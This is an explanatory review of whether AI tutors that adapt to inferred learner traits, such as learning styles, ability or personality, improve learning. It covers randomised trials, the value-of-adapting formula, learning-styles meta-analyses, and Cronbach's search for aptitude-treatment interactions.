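# Does Adapting AI Tutoring to Inferred Learner Traits Improve Learning?

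## What it means to adapt a tutor to a learner, and how to test whether it works

An AI tutor is a computer program that teaches one person at a time, usually through conversation. Until a few years ago, programmers had to write every teaching rule by hand. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a developer can now build a fluent tutor from a single prompt, and such tutors reach millions of students (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, 2026).

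Much of the appeal of AI tutors lies in personalization, which *Developing Personalized Education* (Tetzlaff, Schmiedek and Brod, 2021) defines as using data to adjust any part of teaching to relevant characteristics of a particular learner. The paper traces the modern hope for personalization to the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported in 1984 that pupils with a personal tutor learned up to two standard deviations more than pupils in ordinary classes. Later studies found much smaller gaps. Bloom attributed the gap to tutors' ability to assess each pupil and choose suitable methods and tasks. But personal tutors also give quick feedback and undivided attention, which they could give every pupil in the same way, so the gap doesn't show how much adapting to the pupil adds.

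Suppose a student named Ines is learning about electric circuits from an AI tutor. In the first few sessions, she skips the diagrams and asks for written explanations. The tutor infers that she is a "reading" learner and from then on gives her text instead of diagrams. For this to help her, the inference has to be correct. The tutor also has to act on it by giving her a different lesson from the one another student would get. Finally, the changed lesson has to teach her more about circuits than the unchanged lesson would have. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't guarantee meeting the next.

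Researchers have seldom studied this chain from end to end. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of tutors built on language models. In 20 of them, the tutor explicitly estimated the learner's state, and in 14 of those 20 it used the estimate to choose what to do next. Only nine studies combined an estimate, an action based on it, an explicit teaching strategy and a later result for the learner or the task. *Learning Context Matters* (2026) argues that in much of this work, researchers assume a model will personalize its teaching once it has information about the learner, and never measure whether that information changes the teaching plan.

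### Traits, knowledge and preferences

A trait is a fairly stable characteristic of a person, such as general ability or a score on one of the Big Five, the broad dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality. A learning style would also be a trait, if learning styles exist. It is a category, such as visual or auditory, for how a person is said to learn best, and it usually comes from a questionnaire. A knowledge state is what the learner currently knows and can do in the subject, such as whether Ines can work out the current through two resistors in series, and it may change within the hour. A preference is what she says she likes, or what she picks when she has a choice, whether or not it helps her learn.

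A tutor could measure a trait once and rely on the result for months, but a measurement of a learner's knowledge state goes out of date as soon as the learner learns something. Tetzlaff and colleagues therefore describe adaptation to knowledge states as a loop of assessing the learner, teaching, assessing again, and adjusting.

A tutor can easily mistake a preference or a skill for a trait. Ines asks for text, which is a preference, and the tutor records a "reading" style, which would be a trait. But perhaps she has read a great deal since she was six and follows a dense paragraph faster than her classmates do, while nobody has ever taught her to read a circuit diagram. In that case the tutor has detected a skill she built through practice, and she could learn to read diagrams the same way. A tutor that adapts to the style will keep diagrams away from her for good, while one that adapts to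 the missing skill will teach her the symbols, which she needs to get far in electricity. Her reading skill also doesn't settle which lesson is better for her today, because she may understand text better than her classmates and still learn more about circuits from a diagram.

### Five views of what a tutor should do

The best-known proposal is to match teaching to each person's learning style. Rita and Kenneth Dunn, David Kolb and the designers of dozens of other questionnaires hold that people differ in how they best take in information. Most of them also hold that people learn more when teaching fits their style, which is called the matching or meshing hypothesis. Many teachers and sellers of the questionnaires accept this hypothesis, though reviewers have found little sound evidence for it.

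The American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Richard Snow focused on adapting teaching to learners' ability and personality. Shute and Towle (2003), in *Adaptive E-Learning*, applied their approach to online teaching and argued that software should measure these traits and choose a learning environment to suit them. *PATS* (2026) does something similar with language models, matching a tutor's strategies to a student's personality, though so far only in simulated conversations.

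Tetzlaff and colleagues think a single early measurement of a stable aptitude misses what matters most, because learners change while they learn. They want the tutor to track the learner's current knowledge and other things that shift during a course, and to keep adjusting.

Other educators start from the learner's willingness to carry on, because a pupil who abandons a lesson learns nothing more from it. Some let pupils set their own goals and choose their own tasks, assuming that learners know what is best for them. Others, such as the education researcher Candace Walkington, adapt the material to keep pupils motivated, for example by drawing on their interests.

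The last view is that everyone should get the same good teaching. In *Learning Styles* (2008), the cognitive psychologists Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues urge educators to look first for methods that improve everyone's learning. Their example is practice testing, which appears to strengthen memory at every level of prior knowledge. They worry that believing learners differ enormously draws attention away from such methods.

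These camps agree more than they appear to. Pashler and colleagues call it undeniable that the best instruction for a student often depends on what the student already knows, and Shute and Towle count incoming knowledge as one of the aptitudes to match. The camps agree that learners differ, but disagree about which differences change what the best lesson is, how long those differences last, and whether a learner's preferences help identify them.

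### Trials and effect sizes

Evidence on such questions comes mainly from randomised trials. Researchers randomly assign learners to different kinds of teaching, so that the groups are alike on average in everything else, and then compare their test results. What a trial can show depends on what teaching the comparison group receives.

*StudentBench* (2026) reports that 13 AI tutors, taken together, produced learning gains equivalent to those of human tutors on material from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools, in which expert tutors checked every message the AI drafted. Pupils with the supervised AI solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils with human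 tutors alone. Both results are good evidence that AI can tutor, but neither isolates the effect of adaptation, because the human tutors were also free to adapt.

A trial that compares adaptive software with ordinary schooling doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation. Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, found that adaptive software in Indian public schools raised scores by 0.22 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.20 in Hindi after 18 months, but adaptation was only one part of the program the pupils received.

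To isolate the effect of adaptation, a researcher has to keep the tutor the same and vary only whether it adapts. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. Every student had the same lessons and the same chatbot. For a randomly chosen half, an algorithm estimated each student's knowledge state and picked the difficulty of the next problem. The other half worked through the problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. Among the 770 students in the analysis, the adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam.

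The exam was on paper, with no digital devices in the room. This matters because a student can appear competent with the tutor's help but struggle without it. The best measure of lasting learning is an unassisted delayed test, which learners take without the tutor some time after the lesson.

*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports a similar comparison on a narrower question, feedback after a mistake, with results less favorable to personalization. Adding explanations of each student's own errors to generic explanations made no detectable difference to learning. A tutor that stepped in after every error and used questions to lead the student back to the right answer did help. This tutor responded to what each student had just done, but its policy of stepping in was the same for everyone who used it.

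Studies report results like these in standard deviations (SD) because tests have different scales. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. An effect size, written as d, g or a figure in SD, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a gain of 2 points is an effect of 0.2 SD, which would lift a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

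Such figures are easier to interpret alongside the effects of human tutoring and ordinary schooling. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) cites meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, that put the effect of human tutoring at 0.36 SD. It also cites a figure of 0.21 SD for nonprofessional tutors. Chung and colleagues use an estimate that students in strong school systems gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD in a school year, and so equate their 0.15 SD with six to nine months of schooling, though they note that such conversions may vary by subject. Their 0.15 SD is also uncertain, because its standard error of 0.067 gives a 95% range of roughly 0.02 to 0.28, from almost no effect to a very good result.

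### When the best method depends on the learner

The average effect of a teaching method doesn't show whether different learners need different teaching. To find out, researchers look for an interaction, where the difference between two methods is larger in one group of learners than in another. Cronbach named the educational kind the aptitude-treatment interaction (ATI), in which the effect of a teaching method (the treatment) depends on a characteristic of the learner (the aptitude). In a crossover interaction, one method is best for one group and a different method is best for another.

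Pashler and colleagues set four conditions for a valid test of learning styles, and the same conditions serve for any other trait:

1. Researchers sort learners into at least two groups by some measure of the trait.
2. Within each group, they assign learners at random to one of at least two teaching methods.
3. All learners take the same test.
4. The method that gives one group its best result is not the method that gives another group its best result.

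Shute and Towle describe an experiment in which more than 300 adults with no training in electronics learned about circuits from a computer tutor. Learners were randomly assigned to one of two versions, and all took the same four tests. One version stated the relevant rule after each problem, while the other named the variables and left learners to work out the rule. Learners who spent more of their time exploring the program's optional features did better when they had to find the rules themselves, and those who explored less did better when the tutor stated them.

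The main weakness is how the researchers identified explorers. They relied on what people did during the lessons, when the version of the tutor they had been assigned could already have influenced their behavior. The amount of exploring did not differ between the two versions, which is reassuring. But a tutor can't adapt to explorers if they are identified only at the end of the course.

The fourth condition is the easiest to miss. Suppose that group A averages 70 points with method 1 and 60 with method 2, while group B averages 66 and 62. Method 1's advantage is 10 points in group A but only 4 in group B. That difference is an interaction, and with enough learners it will be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. Yet both groups do better with method 1, so every learner should get it, regardless of group.

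A graph can hide the fact that method 1 is better for both groups. If the groups are on the horizontal axis and each method has a line, the line for method 1 is always on top. If the methods are on the horizontal axis and each group has a line, the same four numbers produce lines that cross, because group A does better than group B under method 1 and worse under method 2. Pashler and colleagues warn against treating this second kind of crossing as evidence, and accept a crossing only when the learner's style is on the horizontal axis. Medical researchers make much the same distinction. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* calls an interaction quantitative when a treatment helps every subgroup by differing amounts, and qualitative when it helps one subgroup and is useless or harmful in another.

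Pashler and colleagues concede one exception in a footnote. If a method helps one group and makes no difference to the other, sorting learners may still be worthwhile, because the school can limit the extra effort to those who benefit. This saves money or time, but nobody learns more than they would if everyone got the method.

### The value of adapting

The fair baseline for an adaptive tutor is the best uniform method, the single method with the highest average result when everyone gets it. The value of adapting is then:

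**Value of adapting = (average over groups of each group's best result) − (result of the best uniform method)**

The average weights each group by its share of the learners. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (Li and Brunskill, 2026) and *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) use the same quantity. *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care* (Basu and Meltzer, 2007) sets out a closely related quantity from health economics, the "expected value of individualized care".

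In a hypothetical example of the formula, two groups of equal size take the same test, and this time there is a true crossover.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 | 60 |
| Group B | 62 | 66 |
| Everyone | 66 | 63 |

If each group gets its better method, the average is 68, halfway between 70 and 66. If each group gets its worse method, the average is 61, so matched teaching beats mismatched teaching by 7 points. But a sensible school that didn't sort its learners would give everyone method 1 and average 66, so adapting gains it only 2 points. On a test with a standard deviation of 10, the same four scores therefore give an effect of 0.7 SD when matched teaching is compared with mismatched teaching, and 0.2 SD when it is compared with method 1 for everyone.

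The whole gain comes from group B, because only group B's teaching changes. Its learners make up half the population and gain 4 points each. If they made up a fifth, the average gain across all learners would be 0.8 points, even with every learner sorted correctly.

Many studies of matched teaching, especially in research on learning styles, report the larger figure, the gap between matched and mismatched teaching. With two equal groups, that gap is always half the interaction, so it can be positive even without a crossover. In the earlier example, group A scores 70 with method 1 and 60 with method 2, while group B scores 66 and 62. If a tutor gives method 1 to group A and method 2 to group B, believing that these suit them, the average is 66. The reverse assignment averages 63, so matching appears to help by 3 points. But giving everyone method 1 would have averaged 68, 2 points more than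 matching. A study that compared only matched with mismatched teaching would miss this loss and count the matching as a success.

Shchetkina and Berman make the same point with two imaginary marketing experiments that compare two text messages. The interaction between message and customer income is identical in both experiments. In the first, the average responses to the messages are close, at 24.5 and 26.5, and choosing the message by income raises the average to 26.9, a gain of 0.4 over sending everyone the better message. In the second, the averages are 19.5 and 31.5, and personalizing gains nothing because the same message does better at practically every income.

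They also show that the gain shrinks when the same people do well under every treatment. For two treatments with normally distributed results, the most that perfect assignment can gain is

s × φ(d/s) − d × [1 − Φ(d/s)]

Here d is the average advantage of the better treatment, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal curve. The term s measures how much that advantage varies from person to person. It equals σ√(2(1 − ρ)), where σ is the spread of results under each treatment and ρ is the correlation between a person's results under the two.

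Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and two teaching methods differ by 2 points on average. If pupils' scores under the two methods have a correlation of 0.8, giving each pupil the method that suits them best raises the average score by 1.6 points over giving everyone the method with the higher average. The gain falls to 0.5 points if the correlation is 0.95. A high correlation is a realistic worry in schools, where able pupils tend to do better than others whichever method they get. Both gains are upper limits, because they assume the tutor knows how each pupil would do under both methods.

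In practice, a tutor has to learn from limited data which method suits which learner. Li and Brunskill point out that finding the best method for each of several groups takes far more data than finding the best one overall, so a personalized policy can do worse than a uniform one, even though in theory it never should. They therefore built a statistical test that uses one part of a dataset to select the personalized policy and the best single option, and another to compare them.

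One of Li and Brunskill's datasets came from a trial of short behavioural exercises, such as making a study plan, with almost 200,000 learners in 247 online courses. Assigning the exercises by six facts about each learner raised course completion by an estimated 0.18%, with a margin of error of 0.26%, so the gain could easily be zero. In the same test on jokes, choosing a joke by a person's earlier ratings had a clear benefit, raising the average rating by 0.13 on a scale they give as out of 5. Different people like different jokes, but the exercise that best helps someone complete a course apparently varies much less from person to person, or varies in ways that those six facts do not capture. Course completion is also an imperfect measure of learning.

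Even a well-designed trial can overstate the value of adapting if its baseline is weak. Chung and colleagues took their fixed order of problems from common practice, and a better fixed order may exist. If it does, part of their 0.15 SD effect comes from the weakness of the order they used.

Whether adapting is worthwhile also depends on its cost. *The Role of the Expected Value of Individualized Care in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* estimates the total value of individualizing glaucoma treatment at €580 per patient in a simulation, and recommends comparing the part of that value that depends on knowable facts about the patient with the cost of individualizing. In 2008, Pashler and colleagues asked for large and robust interactions because matching then meant testing pupils, training teachers, writing several versions of each lesson and perhaps hiring more staff. An AI tutor can write a second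 version of a lesson for almost nothing, so a 2-point gain that would not have justified those expenses might now be worthwhile, provided the tutor puts learners in the right group often enough to achieve it.

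## Matching teaching to learning styles

A 2004 review cited by Pashler and colleagues described 71 schemes for sorting learners into styles, and the reviewers didn't think they had found them all.

### What proponents claim and why it appeals

Rita and Kenneth Dunn's model covers more than the senses. Adults who take its questionnaire report whether they learn best by hearing someone talk, whether they think in words or in mental images, and whether their desk is usually messy. David Kolb's inventory measures how people prefer to perceive things, from concrete to abstract, and how they prefer to process them, from active experimentation to reflective observation. The four combinations give four types, called divergers, assimilators, convergers and accommodators. The simpler VARK model, which Fleming and Mills published in 1992, sorts people into visual, auditory, read/write and kinesthetic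 (hands-on) learners.

Under the matching hypothesis, a visual learner should get pictures and an auditory learner should get speech. *Providing Instruction Based on Students’ Learning Style Preferences Does Not Improve Learning* (Rogowsky, Calhoun and Tallal, 2020) describes an inventory in the Dunn tradition, for children aged 10 to 13, that advises auditory learners to tell their teachers they need to hear difficult material before reading it. Not all the advice is about matching, since a booklet from the distributor of Kolb's inventory also recommends practicing skills opposite to one's strengths.

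Most teachers accept the hypothesis. Rogowsky and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 242 teachers interested in neuroscience, in which 93% of those in the United Kingdom and 96% of those in the Netherlands agreed that people learn better in their preferred style. In the EducationHQ article *The nonsense learning styles myth has made a huge comeback*, the psychologist John Hattie says he still finds the idea in textbooks and on the websites of Australian and American teacher-training programs, with no hint that researchers dispute it.

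Pashler and colleagues suggest several reasons for the appeal of learning styles. People enjoy finding out what type of person they are, which also helps explain the lasting popularity of the Myers–Briggs personality test. Parents want schools to treat their children as individuals. When a child struggles, it is more comfortable to blame lessons that don't suit the child than a lack of ability or effort.

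People who fill in a learning-style questionnaire on two different days tend to give similar answers, so a student who calls herself a visual learner is reporting a fairly stable preference. Teachers can easily assume that she also learns more when taught visually.

AI tutors make that step even easier. A student can tell a chatbot that she is a visual learner and get diagrams for the rest of the course, or the tutor can guess her style from her requests, as Ines's tutor did.

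### The 2008 review

Pashler and colleagues searched the literature for experiments that met their four conditions, the most important being that different groups should do best with different methods. They would have accepted even a result that contradicted the matching hypothesis, such as verbal learners learning most from pictures and visual learners most from words, because it would still have justified giving the questionnaires.

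They found only one study of classroom teaching that might qualify. In 1999, Sternberg and colleagues tested 324 gifted high school students for analytical, creative and practical ability, and picked out 112 who were much stronger in one of the three. These students took a summer psychology course at Yale, where they were randomly assigned to classes that emphasized analysis, creativity, practical use or memory. Those whose class matched their strongest ability did better on two of three kinds of assessment.

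Pashler and colleagues considered this tenuous evidence. Sternberg's team did not report the average scores in each type of class, and they removed outlying scores without explaining why. They also compared matched with mismatched students, which can make matching look better even when one kind of class is best for everyone. Finally, they grouped students by measured abilities, whereas most commercial questionnaires measure preferences.

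Several sound experiments found no benefit from matching teaching to learning styles. Cook and colleagues taught 123 hospital doctors in training, expecting "sensing" learners to do better when they saw a medical problem before the relevant information and "intuitive" learners to do better with the reverse order. They found no such difference. Constantinidou and Baker presented words to adults as speech, as line drawings or as both. People remembered more when they had seen drawings, and their preference for visual or verbal material did not clearly affect this.

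The reviewers concluded that schools had no adequate reason to use learning-style assessments. They also warned against concluding that every version of the idea had been disproved, because most had never been properly tested.

### Massa and Mayer's electronics lesson

The experiment that Pashler and colleagues found most informative resembles what an AI tutor might do. In 2006, Massa and Mayer built a computer lesson on electronics with two kinds of help screen, one with extra printed text and the other with diagrams and illustrations. If the matching hypothesis is right, verbal learners should have learned more with the text and visual learners more with the diagrams.

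A student can count as a visual learner on one measure and not on another. In an earlier study of 95 college students, *Three Facets of Visual and Verbal Learners*, Mayer and Massa analyzed 14 measures related to the visual-verbal distinction. Questionnaires about thinking style, choices between words and pictures in a lesson, and tests of spatial ability fell into separate clusters.

Massa and Mayer tried nearly 20 such measures with the electronics lesson. Students who said they preferred pictures tended to choose pictorial explanations of technical terms, but students' stated preferences were almost unrelated to their measured visual and verbal abilities. None of the measures identified students who learned more from the matching help screens, and the result held up when the researchers repeated the experiment.

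Using so many measures gave the matching hypothesis many chances to appear correct, since 20 tests of a nonexistent effect at the usual 5% threshold will produce one false positive on average. A tutor that tracked which help screens students opened would have identified their preferences fairly well, but would have had no grounds for choosing one screen over the other.

### Rogowsky's experiments with listening and reading

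Rogowsky, Calhoun and Tallal tested the hypothesis in *Matching Learning Style to Instructional Method* (2015), following a design proposed by Pashler and colleagues. They recruited 121 college graduates aged 25 to 40 in and around New York City. A questionnaire based on the Dunns' model identified 37 auditory learners and 31 who preferred written words. The other 53 had no clear preference between the two.

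Everyone first took a comprehension test in which they listened to some passages and read others. Both groups scored higher when listening. Those who preferred written words did better on both parts, and people with a stronger preference for listening tended to have slightly worse listening comprehension (a correlation of −0.31).

In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 61 of the participants to hear or read about 3,200 words of *Unbroken*, a nonfiction book about the Second World War. The participants answered 48 questions immediately and again two weeks later. For the 41 with a clear style, the average scores were:

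| | Audiobook | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Auditory learners, immediately | 29.8 | 31.4 |
| Visual-word learners, immediately | 34.6 | 34.2 |
| Auditory learners, after two weeks | 26.6 | 28.1 |
| Visual-word learners, after two weeks | 32.7 | 31.8 |

If anything, each group did slightly better with the mismatched format. On the immediate test, matched scores averaged about one point lower. But each combination of style and format had only 10 or 11 people, so the margin of error on that difference is about three points either way. Matching could therefore raise scores by as much as two points, or about 0.4 SD. The experiment is evidence against the large benefits that many teachers expect, but it can't rule out a modest one.

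The 2020 experiment tested 125 fifth graders at a school in rural Pennsylvania. They listened to some short passages, read others, and answered written questions after each one. They filled in the learning-style questionnaire after both tests. Of the 107 children with complete scores, 73 (68%) had no clear preference between seeing and hearing. Among the other 34, visual and auditory learners both did slightly better when listening, rather than each group doing better in its preferred format. The experiment measured immediate comprehension more than lasting learning, and only 12 of the children were auditory learners, so it too could have missed a small effect.

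Visual learners averaged 39.1 points across the two tests, compared with 28.6 for auditory learners. Rogowsky and colleagues suggest that by this age, a preference for listening may reflect trouble with reading. If so, a tutor that switches these children to audio would deprive them of the reading practice they most need.

Scientific American's *The Problem with "Learning Styles"* describes a study by Husmann and O'Loughlin of anatomy students who had taken the VARK questionnaire. Nearly 70% didn't study in the way recommended for their style, and those who did got no better results. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because the students chose their own study methods, but it comes from a real course rather than a laboratory.

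### The best evidence for matching

The best case for matching comes from Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024), who pooled 21 studies with 101 effects and 1,712 participants. They found that matched teaching beat unmatched teaching by 0.32 SD (95% range 0.07 to 0.57; their abstract gives 0.31). A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. They found no sign that journals had inflated the result by publishing mainly positive studies. Neither researcher set out to defend matching. Clinton-Lisell had learned during her training that learning styles were a myth, and Litzinger had stopped using style questionnaires in her own work.

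Results varied widely around the average, and about 91% of that variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The authors estimate that the true effect in a similar study could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.4 to +2.0 SD. They tested whether lesson format, study design or study quality explained the differences, and none did. Only five of the 21 studies met the quality standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, mostly because the others didn't report how reliable their tests were.

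Their table of results gives a separate effect for each style group. A positive number means that the group did better with its supposedly matching format. The following results come from six of the studies:

| Lesson | Visual or reading learners | Auditory learners | Better format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picturing statements or thinking about their sound | +2.13 | −2.87 | Picturing, for both groups |
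| Grammar modules with text or narration | +1.20 | −0.74 | Text, for both groups |
| Definitions of new words in text or audio (delayed test) | −1.47 | +2.58 | Audio, for both groups |
| Grammar lessons in text or audio (delayed writing test) | −0.59 | +1.73 | Audio, for both groups |
| New words on a page or read aloud (first test) | +0.80 | +0.78 | Each group's own |
| Video lecture with or without captions | +0.79 | +0.76 | Each group's own |

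The first row is an experiment by Cuevas and Dawson with 183 students. Visual learners did far better when they pictured the statements, but so did auditory learners. It therefore makes sense to tell all students to picture the statements rather than match the instruction to their learning style.

The third row is more misleading because it raises the average in favor of matching. In Rassaei's study, 62 learners of English read passages in which definitions of new words appeared as text or played as audio. Across both groups, matched learners beat mismatched learners by about 0.6 SD, but both groups did better with audio. Compared with giving everyone audio, matching would switch only the visual learners to text. They would do 1.47 SD worse, and the average over all learners would fall by about 0.7 SD.

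Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger therefore counted how often at least two style groups gained from matching. This happened on 11 of 42 learning outcomes (26%), which is about the rate expected by chance. If matching had no effect and each group's result were equally likely to be positive or negative, two groups would both show a gain 25% of the time.

That comparison is rough because outcomes from the same study are not independent, and four of the 11 are history tests from a single study with only 15 verbal learners. It may also be biased against matching. Where one format is better for everyone, as in the first four rows, matching tends to help one group and hurt the other, so both groups should gain less than 25% of the time.

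A fairer check is to count double losses, where both groups do worse with their own format. If styles made no difference, double losses should be about as common as double gains. The table contains only three double losses among the comparisons of two styles. Six studies have double gains and no double losses, one has only double losses, and one has some of each. A split as uneven as six to one would happen by chance about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence in favor of matching.

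Most of the double gains are also small or uncertain. Judging by the margins of error in the table, both groups' gains are clearly above zero on only five outcomes, from four studies with 157 participants in total. The two smallest had 18 trainee pilots and 13 students of English.

The largest of the four, by Kassaian, is in the fifth row of the table. Its 66 university students learned some new words by ear and others by sight. Even here, adapting would yield less than half the headline effect. If everyone saw the words, matching would change the lesson only for the 29 auditory learners. They would gain 0.78 SD each, which averages to a still worthwhile 0.34 SD over the whole group. But Rogowsky and colleagues list the same study among those that call matching into question, so it is weak evidence on which to base a teaching policy.

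In the caption study, Kam and colleagues used a test to sort 60 students of English by how much they relied on captions. Students who rely on captions may find spoken English hard to follow. If so, captions would probably help them, but providing captions would mean adapting to a skill that improves with practice. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger raise the same possibility about learning styles in general, and add that preference and skill may strengthen each other, since people practice what they enjoy.

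The pooled average also leaves out 12 studies that did not report enough numbers. Four of these found a crossover, according to the authors' descriptions. The other eight include Massa and Mayer's experiments, which found none.

### Why other reviewers report different numbers

Hattie and Timothy O'Leary reviewed 17 earlier meta-analyses in 2025 and reached a much lower figure. The summary in Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025) gives an average effect of 0.04 SD for studies that tested matching, and an average correlation of 0.24 for studies that only correlated learning styles with achievement.

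That correlation shows only that people with certain styles tend to get higher marks, though it is easily mistaken for evidence that matching works. It is about 0.5 SD when converted to the same scale as the other effects, which would be impressive for a teaching method. In both of Rogowsky's experiments, visual learners outscored auditory learners whether they listened or read, and matching did not help either group.

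Hattie and O'Leary think many of the correlational studies confuse learning styles with learning strategies. A strategy is something any learner can be taught to do, such as testing herself or summarizing a chapter. If a questionnaire asks students how they study, those with good habits may get a different "style" from the rest and also do better in exams. In 2009 Hattie averaged eight meta-analyses of learning styles, got an average effect of 0.41 SD, and attributed much of it to this confusion. He told EducationHQ that supporters of learning styles have since moved further from testing the matching hypothesis toward studying what styles correlate with.

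The gap between 0.04 and 0.32 is harder to explain, because both figures concern matching. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger looked only at styles based on the senses, or on words and pictures, and most of their studies were small. Hattie and O'Leary averaged reviews, each with its own rules about which styles and studies to include. When results vary from large losses to large gains, the choice of styles and studies can easily move an average by 0.3 SD. The two figures are also closer than they look, since the lower end of Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger's range is 0.07.

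The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that reviews research for schools, is stricter than either. In the latest update of its learning styles review, in October 2025, it found no studies that met its criteria and gave no estimate of the effect. Most of the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis tested university students, so even read favorably, they provide little evidence about children.

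### When the label is false

Some of the benefit in these studies may come from students' expectations. In a 2015 experiment that Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger describe, Moser and Zumbach gave students a learning-styles test and then told them, incorrectly, that they had scored as visualizers or verbalizers. Students did better when their materials matched this false label, but matching the materials to their real test results made no difference.

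A false label contains no information about how a student learns, so the label itself must have changed how the students worked. A student who believes she is a visualizer may study a diagram with more confidence. She may also give up sooner on a page of text. Either effect would produce the same gap between matched and mismatched lessons. To tell the effects apart, researchers would need to compare both groups with students who received no label.

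Expectations could also have influenced the results of many of the pooled studies, because participants usually answered questions about their style shortly before the lesson. Only three studies clearly gave the questionnaire afterward, and none of them strongly supports matching. One was Rogowsky's experiment with fifth graders. In another, both groups gained from matching, but by only about 0.1 SD. In the third, which taught 40 teenagers about car brakes, pictures helped nearly everyone. Three studies are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest matching helps less when learners have not just been thinking about their style.

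A developer could use this effect by having a tutor say it designed the lesson for "visual learners like you", which might raise a student's score that day whether or not the description was true. But students who believe they can learn in only one way may stop practicing the others. If Ines's tutor keeps calling her a reading learner, she has an excuse to avoid circuit diagrams.

Labels also affect what other people expect of learners. EducationHQ describes a 2023 British study in which parents, teachers and children rated "visual learners" as more intelligent than "hands-on learners". Parents and teachers also predicted that visual learners would get better grades in most core subjects.

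### Whether matching is worth the cost

Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger argue that even if the average gain of 0.32 SD is real, it doesn't justify the effort of matching. Cutting interesting but irrelevant material from a lesson has a similar effect (0.33 SD), and so does breaking the lesson into sections that learners take at their own pace (0.32 SD). When a lesson includes pictures, letting students hear the accompanying words instead of reading them has an effect of about 0.70 SD. A teacher can make each of these changes once for the whole class, whereas matching requires a questionnaire and at least two versions of every lesson.

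The labor matters less for an AI tutor, but the 0.32 SD overstates the benefit of matching because it is an advantage over mismatched teaching, not over the best single format. Many learners also have no style to match. In 85% of the pooled studies, researchers excluded some participants from the final sample because their scores did not allow a confident classification, but a working tutor would have to teach those students too.

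For schools that want to use learning styles anyway, Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger recommend offering everyone more than one format, such as text with relevant pictures. This suits both preferences and helps most students, whatever their style. Hattie and O'Leary, as quoted by the Canadian education writer Downes, recommend "cognitive and metacognitive strategies tailored to task demands". For Ines, that means a circuit diagram with a written explanation beside it, and practice translating between the two.

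## Matching teaching to ability and personality

Ability test scores predict fairly well how much someone will learn from a course, whereas learning-style questionnaires mostly record what people like. Ability is therefore a more promising basis for choosing how to teach someone, and Lee Cronbach, an expert on psychological testing, spent two decades trying to use it that way.

### Cronbach's proposal

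In *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, an address to the American Psychological Association, Cronbach (1957) described a profession split into two groups. Experimental psychologists compared treatments, such as two ways of teaching arithmetic, to find the one with the highest average result, and treated differences between people as noise. Correlational psychologists took the treatment as given and used tests to predict who would succeed under it, as colleges do when they admit the applicants with the highest scores. Neither group asked whether the best treatment depends on the person.

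Cronbach drew each teaching method as a line on a graph of results against aptitude, and wanted schools to divide pupils between methods at the aptitude levels where the lines cross. In one of his examples, one of three methods had the best average result, but the school did better by giving each method to some of its pupils than by giving that one to everyone.

On this view, a test can predict success very well and still not help a school choose a teaching method. Cronbach thought a general intelligence test was probably the wrong way to divide pupils between college-preparatory and other courses, because intelligence helps in both. The school would need a test that predicts who learns more from one course than from the other, and he admitted that nobody had found one. He wanted psychologists to look for aptitudes that predict this difference and to design new teaching methods for people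 who had them.

He cited a study by Wolfgang Böhm in Vienna as evidence that these interactions exist. Some groups watched a film about a boy and his toy elephant at the zoo, while others read the soundtrack as text. Average comprehension was about the same in both conditions, but scores on a general mental test correlated at 0.77 with learning from the film and only 0.30 with learning from the text.

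If scores had the same spread in both formats, a person one standard deviation above average in ability would score 0.47 SD higher with the film than with the text, and a person one standard deviation below average would score 0.47 SD higher with the text. Giving the film to the higher-ability half and the text to the rest would raise the average score by about 0.19 SD compared with using either format for everyone. That gain would be useful, but the estimate is based on one result that Cronbach himself called unexplained.

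### Ten years of searching

Cronbach and Richard Snow spent about ten years collecting and reanalyzing studies of this kind, and published the results in the 1977 handbook *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods*. They hoped to find rules for assigning students to teaching methods, such as one method for students with high verbal and low spatial ability and another for those with the opposite profile.

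They found almost none that held up. Shavelson (2009), in *Lee J. Cronbach*, a memoir by a former student, quotes Cronbach's later conclusion that "almost no ATI effects were confirmed by multiple studies". Even an obvious match was unreliable, since tests of spatial ability only sometimes predicted how well students learned from lessons full of diagrams. Whitener (1988), in *The Utility of the Interaction of Aptitude with Instructional Support in Training*, cites an earlier review by Bracht that found a crossover in only 5 of 90 studies.

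Cronbach had already offered an explanation in a second address, in 1975. Von Hippel and Schuetze (2025), in *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, quote his complaint that "successive studies employing the same treatment variable find different interactions". He suspected that the interactions depended on other factors. Structured lessons might help less able pupils in mathematics but not in history, for example, and in mathematics only if the pupils were anxious. Each new condition leads to another, which Cronbach compared to a hall of mirrors.

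He also thought that some interactions changed as society changed, so a rule could be out of date by the time anyone had confirmed it. He concluded that psychologists could not accumulate such findings into a lasting theory. Shavelson is reluctant to accept such a bleak conclusion and still hopes for more durable knowledge.

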